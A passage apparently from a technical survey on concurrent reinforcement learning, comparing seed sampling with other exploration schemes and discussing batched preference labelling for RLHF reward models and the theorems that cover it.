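|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL, one draw per agent and episode | no | yes | yes |
| New draw at every step | yes | no | yes |
| Optimism (UCRL) | yes | yes | no |
| Seed sampling | yes | yes | yes |

Seed sampling separates the random part of a posterior draw from the part that depends on data. At the start, agent k draws a random seed z<sub>k</sub> and keeps it. Whenever it acts, it combines the seed with the latest shared posterior. For normally distributed rewards with posterior mean μ<sub>t</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>t</sub>, its sampled rewards are

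$$\hat\theta_{k,t} = \mu_t + D_t z_k,$$

where D<sub>t</sub> is a matrix square root of Σ<sub>t</sub>. Take an arm with posterior mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. An agent with seed 1 acts as if its mean were 0.8, and an agent with seed −1 as if it were 0.2. If another agent's pull changes the posterior to mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.21, these values become 0.66 and 0.24. Both agents have learned from the new result, but the first is still optimistic and the second still pessimistic.

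Transition probabilities need a different construction. A Dirichlet sample can be drawn by adding up independent exponential random numbers for each possible next state, one per count, and dividing each sum by the total. The seed is a long list of these exponential numbers. Each observed transition adds the next number on the list to the sum for the state that was reached, so the draw changes gradually as data arrive.

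Another version works like ensemble sampling. Each agent is one member of the ensemble, and its seed consists of its starting point and noise terms. This version also has the problem of reused noise, because the data an agent collects depend on its seed. With many agents, most of the data come from the others, which should weaken this dependence.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy tested what happens when a method lacks commitment or diversity. In one problem, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 points. One end gives a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, but the agents do not know which is which. With seed sampling, about half go each way, and as soon as one reaches an end, any heading for the penalty turn round. Agents that draw a new posterior sample at every step wander back and forth, so adding more of them did not reduce the average regret.

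A second problem has ten separate paths with the same expected reward at the end, but one path's reward is slightly more uncertain than the rest. With optimism, every agent therefore takes that path until results arrive. Optimism needed 100,000 agents to reach the average regret that seed sampling reached with 100. In a third problem, 10,000 agents looked for the best ten-step route through a random network. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 50 percent higher with optimism and 191 percent higher with a new draw at every step.

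A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also tests balancing a pole on a cart. With enough agents, seed sampling reached a high reward within 20 seconds of learning, while the three alternatives improved much more slowly or not at all.

The 2018 simulations and the informal arguments behind them did not establish a regret bound. In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for N agents that run RLSVI on shared data. Regret per agent falls like 1/√N, so each of 100 agents has a tenth of the regret of one agent working alone. They also group similar state-action pairs and treat each group as a single pair. If the true values within a group differ by up to ε, each agent loses on the order of ε per step.

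To save memory, their algorithm keeps only the data from the latest episode. For K episodes, this reduces storage by a factor of K but makes the regret bound √K times larger than earlier bounds for RLSVI. Those earlier bounds grow as √K, so the new one grows linearly in K. Adding agents improves the estimates, but running more episodes does not, because the learner discards earlier data.

### Batches of preference labels

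In published experiments with language models, the batches are small compared with the total number of labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated their reward model after every 32 labels, and Asghari and colleagues updated both models after every 64, or about 3,100 times in all. If each batch had instead doubled the total number of labels, 12 updates after the first 64 labels would have taken the total past 200,000. The bandit results suggest that such a schedule might be adequate for learning the rewards of a fixed set of responses. They do not cover the case where a language model has to improve before it produces any good responses.

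Each batch in these experiments contains different prompts, so infomax does not repeat a pair. Its queries can still be redundant, because it scores each prompt separately. Suppose each prompt has 16 candidate responses, covering every combination of four features: short or long, formal or informal, with or without an example, and with or without a caveat. Four weights determine the reward, and each has an independent standard normal prior. Infomax gives the highest scores to the eight pairs that differ in all four features, and a tiny difference in estimated uncertainty would make it choose the same one for every prompt. All 64 labels would then measure the same combination of the four weights.

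Even if each label were as informative as possible, the total variance of the weights would fall only from 4 to about 3. Under double Thompson sampling, the two responses would differ in a random set of features, and the same number of labels would reduce the total variance to about 0.4. Infomax would need about four batches to cover all the directions. Real prompts are more varied than in this example, but real reward models also have many more features.

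A learner could avoid the repetition by choosing the batch jointly. Under a normal approximation in which each label carries a known amount of information, the reduction in uncertainty depends on the pair but not on the rater's answer. The learner can therefore update its covariance after adding each pair to the batch, before any labels arrive. Ensembles can't be updated this way, because their heads need actual labels to train on. Ten linear heads also differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, so infomax does not account for uncertainty in any other direction. Melo and colleagues dealt with redundancy by favouring prompts unlike those already labelled. Asghari and colleagues, who take their prompts in random order, list choosing informative prompts as future work.

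Seed sampling's requirement that the learner commit to a draw matters less here if the learner scores complete responses, because it then uses one draw for the whole response. Commitment would matter again in a long conversation or an agent's task, where the benefit of an early question may appear only several turns later.

**Labels on responses from an outdated policy** remain valid for the reward model, because the Bradley-Terry probability depends on the two responses and not on the policy that generated them. But they may be less useful if the current policy no longer generates such responses. Asghari and colleagues note that updating the policy more often improves periodic RLHF but requires more computation.

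Their online system uses a simulated rater that returns labels immediately. With human raters, it would also have to handle late labels. The reward model should make this easier because it scores new responses without waiting for a rater. The language model could therefore continue to train while labels are outstanding, although on slightly outdated reward estimates.

**Disagreement among raters** can make a batch less informative than the same number of independent labels. Suppose four people each label 16 of the 64 pairs, all the labels bear on the same question, and two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because of personal taste. The variance of the average is then 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 times as large as for independent labels, so the batch is only as informative as about 26 independent labels. A posterior computed as if the labels were independent would be too narrow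 by a factor of about 1.6. Spreading the pairs over 64 people would remove the correlation within the batch, but it would return across batches as the same people labelled later ones.

### Which theorems cover preferences

All of the theorems in this section concern numerical rewards:

| Theorem | Setting | What the learner samples from |
|---|---|---|
| Karbasi and colleagues | adaptive batches | beta or normal distributions with exact formulas |
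| Kalkanlı and Özgür | adaptive batches | widened normal distribution |
| Åkerblom and colleagues | fixed batches | exact normal posterior |
| Wu and Wager | delays | exact beta posterior |
| Kuang and colleagues | delays | widened normal distribution, or Langevin samples |
| Chen and colleagues | concurrent agents | values fitted to noisy rewards |

The theorems on Thompson sampling from preferences in the earlier section cover comparisons, but they assume that the learner updates after each one, and they do not cover ensembles or neural reward models. Neither those theorems nor the ones in this section apply to a system that uses an ensemble to choose 64 comparisons at a time.

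Part of the argument for batches does carry over. Given the data available at the start of a batch, the sampled and true models still have the same distribution, so Wu and Sun's two-policy identity holds for every comparison in the batch. Batching also does not change the bound on the error that an approximate posterior adds to each comparison. A complete proof would still have to bound how much a batch of comparisons reduces uncertainty about differences in reward. The cancellation in the proof by Åkerblom and colleagues relies on observing every segment of a route separately, whereas a preference label is a single noisy observation that reflects all the differences between two responses.
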